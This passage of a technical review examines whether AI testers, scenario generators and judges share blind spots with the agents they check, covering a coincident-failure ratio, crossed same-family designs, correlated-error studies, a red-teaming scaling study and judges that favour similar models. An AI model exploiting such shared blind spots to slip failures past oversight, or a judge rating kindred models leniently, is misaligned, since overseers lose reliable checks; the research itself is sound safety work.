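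Repeating a method therefore brings diminishing returns. In the invented marketplace, one run of generator A misses 70% of the failure types, and ten runs still miss 40%. If every type had the same chance of being caught, ten runs would miss less than 3%. They miss more because a type that the first run missed is quite likely to be one that A can't catch at all.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues also had data from an experiment in which psychologists trained students in railway signalling and asked them to verify two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions, 27 students had looked for the faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. The data show how often students missed a fault.

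| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test runner | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, from the data | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In Program 2 the covariance was negative (−0.038), and combining the methods worked better than it would have if their misses were independent. Code readers were much worse than test runners at finding faults in the labels for certain train routes, but better at finding the rest. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive (0.004), but a code reader and a test runner together still missed fewer faults than two code readers, so a second method can be worth using even when the covariance isn't negative.

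The subjects were students, each program had eight faults, and the two ways of working were very different. Two language models given the same instructions to write scenarios may differ much less than those two methods. The sign of the covariance also changed between two programs in one experiment, so a covariance measured on one kind of agent may not hold for another.

Littlewood and colleagues show that a developer with no reason to prefer one method to another, whether used once or repeatedly, should divide the testing budget among them as evenly as possible. Five runs over three generators, for example, should be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

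The condition matters because adding a different but weak method can help less than rerunning a good one. In the marketplace, a second run of generator A cuts the share of missed types from 70% to 55%. A generator that missed 90% of types, independently of A, would cut it only to 63%. The weak generator becomes more useful once A has found nearly everything it can.

### The coincident-failure ratio

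Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence with a ratio, $\rho$. It divides the observed escape rate by the rate that independence would predict:

$$\rho=\frac{\hat P_{\text{esc}}}{\hat P_{\text{emit}}\,\hat P_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Here $\hat P_{\text{emit}}$ is how often the agent fails, and $\hat P_{\text{miss}}$ is how often the tester misses failures that someone planted without using the agent. The escape rate is the agent's failure rate times the tester's miss rate on the agent's own failures, so the agent's failure rate cancels. This leaves the tester's miss rate on the agent's own failures divided by its miss rate on the planted ones.

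Suppose again that the agent fails in 20% of cases. The tester misses 70% of these failures, so 14% of all cases are undetected failures. The tester misses 50% of seeded failures, so under independence 20% × 50% = 10% of cases would be undetected failures. The ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 14/10, or 1.4, which is also 70/50. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the tester is better at catching this agent's failures than seeded ones.

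To estimate ρ, researchers need a probe set of known failures, some from the agent and some seeded. Ghanem also asks for matched cases without a failure, which would expose a tester that flags everything. The agent's own failures have to be found by some means other than the tester, such as users' complaints. If the tester had found them all, its miss rate on them would be zero by construction.

Seeding is easy when the tester reviews finished code, because a researcher can insert a bug. It's harder when the tester is a generator that looks for failures in a working agent. The researcher would have to plant a failure, perhaps by instructing the agent to accept the first offer whenever a seller mentions a deadline, and then check whether the generator's scenarios expose it. This is Kaur's positive control, repeated for many failures.

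Ghanem wants ρ reported separately for each class of failure, with confidence intervals, because a tester can be independent of an agent on one class and share its blind spots on another. That requires a lot of data. With 100 failures of each origin and miss rates of 70% and 50%, an approximate 95% interval for ρ is 1.1 to 1.8. Splitting those failures into five equal classes with the same miss rates widens the interval for each class to about 0.8 to 2.4, which includes 1, the value under independence.

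ρ also shouldn't be used to rank testers. A tester that misses every failure, whatever its origin, has a ρ of exactly 1. One that misses 10% of seeded failures and 40% of the agent's own has a ρ of 4, yet it lets only 8% of cases escape, compared with 14% in the example above. The miss rates have to be reported alongside the ratio.

### When seeded failures are easier

ρ may be above 1 because the seeded failures are easier to find than the agent's own. A person who plants bugs may choose obvious ones, while the failures that remain in a finished agent are those its developer's checks missed. A ρ above 1 therefore doesn't establish that the agent and the tester share blind spots because of their origin.

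The market example has this problem. Three quarters of the agent's failures occur in markets with a later offer, where the tester misses 90% of failures, and one quarter occur in single-offer markets, where it misses 10%. The tester therefore misses 70% of the agent's failures on average. It misses 50% of the seeded failures because the researcher spread them evenly over the two kinds of market. If the researcher instead seeds three quarters of the failures in markets with a later offer, the tester misses 70% of all seeded failures too, and ρ falls from 1.4 to 1.

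Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. If the two kinds of market are equally common in use, the even spread shows how much the independence estimate understates the escape rate. Isolating the effect of shared origin requires seeded failures that match the agent's own in difficulty. Ghanem's protocol matches the cases without failures but doesn't require this for the seeded ones.

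But matching on the kind of market can remove the effect that the researcher is looking for. Markets with a later offer may be hard for this tester precisely because it learned about negotiation from the same training as the agent. The researcher therefore has to measure difficulty with testers unrelated to the agent. If an equally able generator from another family also has a ρ of 1.4 on the same probe set, the agent's failures are probably just harder for testers in general. If its ρ is 1, shared origin becomes a better explanation, and a crossed design, with agents and testers from both families, would test it further.

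If a model from the tester's family writes the seeded failures, the tester may miss them for the same reasons that it misses the agent's failures. That would push ρ towards 1 and hide the overlap.

### What generator and agent can share

Ghanem divides shared origin into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The examples in this table apply them to the marketplace.

| What is shared | Possible effect | Does another developer's generator avoid it? |
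|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both have mostly read about negotiations that end with the first acceptable offer | Usually not, because developers use much of the same public text |
| Model lineage, such as base weights or a common teacher model | Both make nearly the same errors | Only if the developers didn't start from the same model |
| Alignment training and the developer's own tests | Both treat quick agreement as helpful | Mostly |
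| Toolchain and context, such as prompts and data sources | The same wrong price list misleads both | No, if the test software stays the same |
| Method of checking | A learned judge finds the agent's excuse convincing | No, if the new checker is also a language model |
| Standard of comparison | The specification never says that the agent must compare offers | No, if the specification stays the same |

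Using a generator from a different vendor is therefore weak evidence that its errors are independent of the agent's. Ghanem cites work by Tihanyi and colleagues in which nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

Shared tools can make two checks dependent even without a language model. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite-catalogue pipeline in which two checking routes imported the same table of status codes. The table had the wrong meanings for some codes, so both routes made the same mistakes every time, and comparing their results could never reveal them. Someone found the errors by reading the catalogue's own documentation.

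Under the definition of family used here, the first three rows of the table concern family and the last three concern the test set-up. To isolate the effect of family, a researcher should change the generator and keep the set-up fixed, but a developer who wants to find more failures may gain more from changing the set-up. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) instead divides independence into model, context, criterion and responsibility. Its practical rule is that if review by a different model doesn't reduce shared errors once the other factors are held constant, nobody should treat a different model as proof of independence.

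### Ghanem's untested hypotheses

Ghanem reports no experiment and presents the central claims as hypotheses. The first is that ρ exceeds 1 when builder and verifier share an origin, especially for flaws of meaning rather than syntax. Ghanem would consider it refuted if ρ for same-origin pairs were indistinguishable from 1 in every class of flaw. But confirming this hypothesis wouldn't show that origin matters, because by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, ρ should exceed 1 for unrelated pairs too. Testing whether origin matters requires comparing ρ between same-origin and other pairs, which Ghanem's proposed protocol would do on one probe set.

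The second hypothesis is that using different models lowers ρ, but that measured overlap in data, lineage and training predicts ρ better than vendor identity does. It would be wrong if vendor identity alone explained most of the variation in ρ. Outsiders would find it hard to test because measuring data overlap depends partly on developers disclosing what they trained on.

A third hypothesis, from Ghanem, is that human reviewers will share more of a machine's misses if they see its verdict before recording their own. If this is right, people who collect failures to check a generator against should do so before reading its report.

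### The missing number

The theory doesn't determine how large the effect of shared origin is. If an agent fails in 20% of situations and a tester's miss rate averages 50% across all situations, the escape rate can be anywhere from 0%, if the tester catches all of the agent's failures, to 20%, if it catches none.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution. In their example, each program fails with probability 0.0002, and a group of programs fails when most of its members do. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the group's failure probability below one in a billion. Under the assumed distribution, the group needed seventeen programs, though this number would change with a different distribution.

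Even a well-measured distribution would describe an average over many programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that the theorems show which of two strategies is better on average but not by how much, and that a particular pair can be far from the average. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs with majority voting were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, yet some single programs were more reliable than some of the groups.

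## Indirect evidence: how often models make the same mistakes

Hardly anyone has directly measured the covariance between an agent's failures and a generator's misses. Researchers have instead measured, often on a large scale, how much two models' errors overlap when both do the same task. Studies in which one model tests another's work provide more direct evidence, but they cover fewer models.

None of the comparisons below involves a scenario generator. They are evidence about blind spots only if we assume that a model that errs in some situation will also fail to propose that situation as a test, or fail to recognise the error when another model makes it.

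Overlapping errors are better evidence about judges than about generators. Recognising an error usually takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, but proposing a situation where it occurs can take much less. For example, a generator can write a seller who improves his offer on the third day without knowing how a good buyer should respond. A generator might also handle late offers perfectly and still never write one, because they are rare in the text it learned from.

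### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong. They then used regression to estimate how much a shared developer, a shared base architecture and higher accuracy each added to this agreement.

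| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | not estimated |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

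On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy that share neither a developer nor an architecture give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both get wrong, 27 points more than random answers would. Sharing both adds another 14 points, so about two thirds of the excess agreement between models that share both is also present between models that share neither. On Helm, accuracy has about six times as large an effect on agreement as a shared developer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and there the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

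The developer's name can be a poor guide to whether two models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than the random rate even without common training, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore replaces the random rate with a baseline for each question. For each pair of models it compares, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question match. A wrong answer that all models tend to give then raises the expected agreement as well as the observed agreement.

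### Adjusting for accuracy

Kim and colleagues' measure excludes every question that either model got right. If a measure counts all questions instead, two accurate models will agree most of the time merely because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

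Suppose each model assigns a probability to every option $o$ of a question $x$. If both models picked answers at random according to these probabilities, their average rate of agreement over the questions in $D$ would be

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Unrelated models with the same averages, which spread their remaining probability evenly over the $k-1$ wrong options, would agree at the rate

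$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

(If the number of options varies, $1/(k-1)$ becomes its average over the questions.) CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, if two models each give the correct answer to four-option questions an average probability of 0.7, they would agree 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 64% of the time, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, while CAPA counts them only to the extent that the models choose the same wrong answer.

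CAPA adjusts for accuracy but not for question difficulty. If some questions are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, unrelated models will still score above zero, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. CAPA also requires a fixed list of possible answers, which a negotiation between agents doesn't have.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to study nine models as judges of other models' free-text answers. The judges did not see the answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

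This supports the part of the premise about recognising errors, but not conclusively. The correlation is between overall scores, so it doesn't show that a judge accepts the particular errors it would make itself. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrate weaker models, especially models related to the judge, but they used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so any error the two models shared counted as correct.

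### How many independent voters?

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on three sets of questions and correlated their accuracy question by question. On the main set of 20,001 questions, the average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. The gaps on the other two sets were similar, at 0.14 and 0.15.

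Bugaud expresses this overlap as a number of independent voters. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{17}$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how the variation in accuracy divides among separate patterns, the effective number is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

This number would be 17 if the models were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical. It was 2.86 on the main set and between 2.5 and 3.6 across all three sets.

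Model families account for little of this drop. Even if no two models shared a family and every pair correlated at 0.53, the value between families, the formula would give an effective number of 17/(1 + 16 × 0.53²), or about 3.1. The effective number also depends on the formula. A common alternative, based on the variance of an average, gives fewer than two voters for the same correlations.

Bugaud also counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so some of his cross-family pairs come from the same developer. Ten of the 15 same-family pairs consist of Qwen2.5 models, several of which are fine-tuned versions of the same 7B model, and another is the same Molmo model with and without special prompting. Stricter definitions could make the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs larger or smaller.

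### Newer models

Kim et al. and Goel et al. studied models released by early 2025, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them. Both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, which suggested that the overlap between different developers' models would grow as accuracy improved.

In a more recent test, reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs of responses, the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, while those of three of Google's Gemini models averaged 0.42. Across all six models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of models from different developers and 0.40 for pairs from the same developer. If sharing a developer made models' errors more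 alike, the same-developer average would have been clearly higher.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels. The three models from different developers were right 92% of the time, so a few wrong labels could account for many of their "shared errors". Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on ten weaker judges with an average accuracy of 63%, for which a few wrong labels matter much less. They also adjusted the six strong models' errors for difficulty, and the correlation stayed almost the same. But they measured difficulty by the performance of the weaker models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong ones, so the adjustment can't remove much of what makes a question hard for a strong model.

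That 0.07 is limited evidence for pairing a strong tester with a weak one. Some of the difference is arithmetic, because two judges with error rates of 11% and 34% can't have an error correlation above about 0.5, however similar they are. A weak judge also adds its own errors. A majority vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, while a vote of all six strong models and five weak ones was right on 91.5%.

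Among the weaker judges, sharing a family lowered the error correlation by 0.08 on one dataset and raised it by 0.19 on another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports no detectable family effect among 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities, but a large effect of using the same model twice. On its four datasets, single answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for single answers from different models. Rerunning a generator is therefore a poor substitute for testing with a sibling model, and quoting results for one as results for the other would be misleading.

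Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. This figure exaggerates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

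### One specification, 48 programs

Writing a program is closer to an agent's work than choosing an answer, and a program can be tested on a great many inputs. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without communicating. The program takes radar data as points in two dimensions, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

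*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with language models as the programmers. The researchers used five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models in total. They asked each model for one program in each of three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal), which made 69 configurations. Twelve runs produced no usable program, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

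To find the number of joint failures expected by chance, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. If the programs failed independently, the probability that two or more failed on the same input would be

$$P_m=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j),$$

which is one minus the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one. Multiplying by a million gives the expected counts below.

| Programs | Number | Inputs on which two or more should fail | Inputs on which two or more did fail |
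|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |
| All | 48 | 115.4 | 429 |

The 419 inputs are nearly the same in each language, because only 429 inputs in the whole collection caused two or more programs to fail. Any two languages must therefore share at least 409 of their 419. Changing the programming language had almost no effect on which inputs caused these joint failures.

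The researchers then calculated φ, the correlation between two programs' failures, for each pair of programs. φ is undefined if either program never fails, and 27 of the 48 never did, including all 11 from Codex. That left 210 pairs. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same coding tool (65%) and 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Pairs with no positive correlation were rarer within a tool (6 of 52) than between tools (50 of 158).

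The evidence for a modest family effect in these percentages is much weaker than 210 pairs would suggest. Programs with identical failures form groups, and 21 programs can produce 121 identical pairs only if one group has 16 programs and another has two. Sixteen programs therefore failed on exactly the same inputs, probably because of a single shared fault. The difference between 65% and 55% depends largely on how those 16 happen to be spread over the tools. The tools also don't match model families exactly, since OpenCode ran both Qwen and Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

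Most of the failures came from a fault in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the 15 conditions require. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be larger. For example, a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the specified radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer.

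This case shows that finding a failing input and recognising the failure can be separate problems. Random sampling reached the failing inputs without any understanding of geometry, so nobody had to think of a flat triangle, but it took many attempts. A failure that occurs on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests, which helps explain how the faulty programs passed the acceptance stage. Even given the failing inputs, a tester that based its expected answers on the circumcircle formula would mark all 419 outputs as correct.

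A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification didn't say how to measure an angle. Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro used one interpretation and the reference program used the other, so their results differed when an angle was extremely close to the threshold. A tester from any model family could have made the same choice if it worked from the same text.

Redundancy still helped, and voting eliminated the worst individual errors, though not the shared one. The researchers let all 17,296 possible groups of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

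### Repeated attempts by the same model

The Knight–Leveson repetition has one program per configuration, so it can't show how much a model's mistakes overlap across its own attempts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures this. Twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems five times in each combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests. Another 40% were fully correct, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed others.

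Two programs that fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests would share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average by chance. The researchers score each pair by how many standard deviations the observed number lies above this average. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests would share 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four, their score is (4 − 1.6)/0.8, or 3.

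The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. For the average problem, 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on edge cases. These scores don't prove a common cause in the models, because the calculation treats all tests as equally hard. Comparing same-model pairs with different-model pairs is more informative. Same-model pairs scored 0.36 higher on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases. The prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

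Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting improves reliability when programs' failures overlap. They compared the improvement over a single program with what it would be if failures were independent. On average, three programs from one model achieved 27% of that improvement, and three programs from at least two models achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%.

A review of roughly 650 faulty programs showed that some of the apparent diversity in their failures was superficial. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. On another, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from four models, and none came from the strongest models.

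Stronger models' failures were less correlated in this study, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. The difference in measures may explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues check whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas Nogueira and colleagues check whether two partly correct programs fail the same tests. A strong model that avoids common mistakes will overlap less with weak models on the second measure, even if it shares its remaining errors with other strong models.

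The study also offers a little evidence about proposing tests. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the scripts that generated the test inputs, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison to avoid bias. Its inputs exposed failures in all twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini from the same developer. A generator can evidently find many failures in a related model when instructed to try boundary values and unusual structures. The researchers did not check which failures it missed, or whether it would have failed its own tests. An instruction like "try the largest input" also has no obvious equivalent in a negotiation, where the generator has to decide for itself what counts as an unusual seller.

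### What a second family can add

Suppose, for illustration, that the premise held completely and that Bugaud's correlations applied to generators. If two generators each miss half of all failure types and their misses have correlation $r$, the probability that both miss a given type is $0.25+0.25r$.

| Second generator | Correlation of misses | Types that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated in every respect | 0 | 25% |
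| Another family | 0.53 | 38% |
| Same family | 0.67 | 42% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 50% |

A second generator from another family would cut the share of missed types from 50% to 38%, compared with 42% for one from the same family. That 4-point difference is worth having if it costs nothing, but it is only about a quarter of the improvement a fully independent generator would bring over one from the same family. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would report that 25% of types were missed, which is 13 percentage points too low. With the error correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured among the newest models, switching developers might bring no improvement.

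Which models are paired can matter more than whether their developers differ. The least correlated pair in Nogueira and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain from voting with three programs and 69% with five. At the other extreme, a vote among five programs from Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, two weak models from different developers, was less reliable than a single one of those programs was on average.

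## Controlled comparisons: testers from the same family and from another

Generator A and agent A come from one family, and generator B and agent B come from another. If both generators test only agent A and generator B finds more failures, the reason could be that generator A shares agent A's blind spots or that generator B is a better tester. To distinguish these explanations, both generators also have to test agent B, which shares a family with generator B instead.

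### The crossed design

Let $R(A\to B)$ be generator A's recall on agent B's failures, and label the other three pairs in the same way. The origin effect on recall is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(R(A\to B)+R(B\to A)\big)-\big(R(A\to A)+R(B\to B)\big)\Big].$$

This is the average recall of the two cross-family pairs minus the average recall of the two same-family pairs. A positive value means sharing a family lowers recall.

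To see why the formula works, suppose recall is a common level $\mu$, plus a term $s_g$ for the generator's skill and a term $v_a$ for how easy the agent's failures are to find, minus a penalty $\delta$ if the generator and agent share a family. The recalls for the cross-family pairs then add up to $2\mu+s_A+s_B+v_A+v_B$. The recalls for the same-family pairs add up to $2\delta$ less, so half the difference is $\delta$. The skill and ease terms cancel because each generator and each agent appears once in each sum.

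The two invented cases below differ only in how well generator B does on agent B.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A on agent A | 30% | 30% |
| Generator B on agent A | 35% | 35% |
| Generator A on agent B | 45% | 45% |
| Generator B on agent B | 40% | 60% |
| Origin effect | +5 points | −5 points |

A developer who tested only agent A would see generator B ahead of generator A by 35% to 30% in both cases. In case 1, the generators are equally good on average, and each does better on the other family's agent. In case 2, generator B does better on both agents, and its lead is larger on its own family's agent, so sharing a family seems to help.

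The formula has a practical problem, because recall requires the total number of failure types in each agent. A ratio avoids this:

$$\frac{R(A\to B)\,R(B\to A)}{R(A\to A)\,R(B\to B)}.$$

Each agent's total appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the totals cancel and the developer needs only the number of failure types each tester finds. Suppose agent A has 200 failure types and agent B has 100. In case 1, the same-family testers find 60 on agent A and 40 on agent B, while the cross-family testers find 70 and 45. The ratio is (45 × 70)/(60 × 40), or 1.31. A value above 1 means cross-family pairs find more than same-family pairs. In case 2 the ratio is 0.88.

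All four pairs need equal testing budgets. If a developer gives its own generator extra runs on its own agent, perhaps because the tools are already set up, that pair's recall rises for a reason unrelated to origin. Equal numbers of runs may not be enough, since one generator may do far more work per run than another.

A study of overlap also needs repeated runs of each generator as a baseline.

Finally, each family needs several models. With one model per family, the penalty $\delta$ also includes every other reason why a particular generator is well suited to testing a particular agent. For example, generator A may happen to write good negotiation scenarios, and agent B may negotiate badly. Three models from each of two families make 36 generator-agent pairs, 18 within a family and 18 across families. Six of the within-family pairs match a model with itself, and researchers should report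 those separately because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models in its family.

### How ability gaps distort the comparison

Small differences in ability can be mistaken for an effect of model family. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to make other models break their safety rules, across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. For each pair, they recorded the share of 50 harmful behaviours that the attacker elicited, with up to 25 attempts per method. This is close to recall on a fixed list. They measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

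More able attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more able than the attacker. If $a$ and $t$ are the exam scores of attacker and target, and $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the median curve across most of the targets is

$$\text{logit}(\text{success})=1.73\,\big[\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t)\big]-0.79.$$

On this curve, an attacker that scores 50% on the exam elicits 31% of the behaviours from a target that also scores 50%. An attacker that scores 53% elicits 36% from the same target. So when two generators are compared on one agent, a three-point difference in their exam scores can look like a five-point origin effect.

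Panfilov and colleagues grouped targets by family only to fit curves, and did not compare same-family pairs with cross-family pairs. The curve for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also predicted attack success against newer Google and OpenAI models well, without a term for the attacker's family. However, none of the attackers came from Google or OpenAI, so a penalty for sharing a family could not have appeared in those results. Models from five open families served as both attackers and targets, so it should be possible to compare same-family and cross-family pairs among them.

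The same curve shows a weakness in the crossed formula. The formula removes differences in ability only if they add up in percentage points. Suppose model A scores 40% on the exam, model B scores 60%, and family makes no difference. The curve then gives the following results.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| Generator B | 64.9% | 31.2% |

The formula gives an origin effect of about +6 points, although the true effect is zero. The ratio gives 0.67, which suggests the opposite, that sharing a family helps. Only a calculation in logits gives the correct answer, because the curve is a straight line on that scale.

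Researchers therefore still need to choose models of similar ability when they cross the families. If A and B had equal exam scores, all four cells would be 31.2% and every version of the calculation would give the same result. When models of equal ability aren't available, researchers can report the effect on several scales. If its sign depends on the scale, they haven't shown an origin effect in either direction.

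### Models that write exams for one another

Research on automatically written benchmarks comes closest to the crossed design. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages that models know poorly: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a test also scored the translations. The researchers then ranked the scores for each text, with 1 as the best. The ranks below are averages over the four languages.

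| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. The average rank was 1.19 on a model's own test and 1.56 on a rival's. The difference of 0.37 places is the crossed contrast for three models instead of two. A shared blind spot would produce a difference in this direction, since a model that does well on its own test has exposed fewer of its own weaknesses.

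But each model also judged its own test. When Xu and colleagues scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a program unrelated to the three models, the average advantage fell to 0.15 places. More than half of the original advantage therefore came from the scoring rather than the texts.

The remaining advantage may have little to do with models avoiding difficult texts. To test this, the researchers had each model write some texts on their own and others together with a reference translation. The texts written with a translation were easier to translate, which is consistent with a model avoiding what it couldn't translate itself. But on Bemba, where each model both wrote and judged, the average advantage was 0.47 places with reference translations and 0.51 without them. If avoidance were the main cause, removing the references should have reduced the advantage.

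A more likely cause is that the models wrote these languages badly, each in its own way. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did. This advantage was smaller on more varied texts. With MetricX-QE as the judge, it averaged 0.25 places on the 50 most repetitive of each model's 200 texts and 0.11 on the 50 most varied.

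When the models wrote their tests in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, the advantage on their own tests disappeared on average. In four of the six comparisons, a model did slightly worse on its own test than on its rivals'. Scenario generators mostly write in languages that models know well, so these results apply to them better than the Bemba results do. On open-ended chat questions, Gemini and Claude had almost no advantage on their own English questions, but GPT-4.1 had one of 0.21 places. That is nearly the same as its 0.22 in Bemba, so poor command of a language can't explain it.

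Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, used seven models and questions with definite answers. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of all seven, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written benchmark. On their own tests, models gained an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Because the seven models were also the reference group, gains and losses on each test cancel, so the average on rivals' tests was slightly negative. The gap between models' average results on their own tests and on rivals' tests is about 0.12 for mathematics and 0.07 for language understanding.

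Yuan and colleagues estimated three sources of this advantage separately:

| Source of the advantage | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The model wrote the answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model chose the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | The model reworded human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

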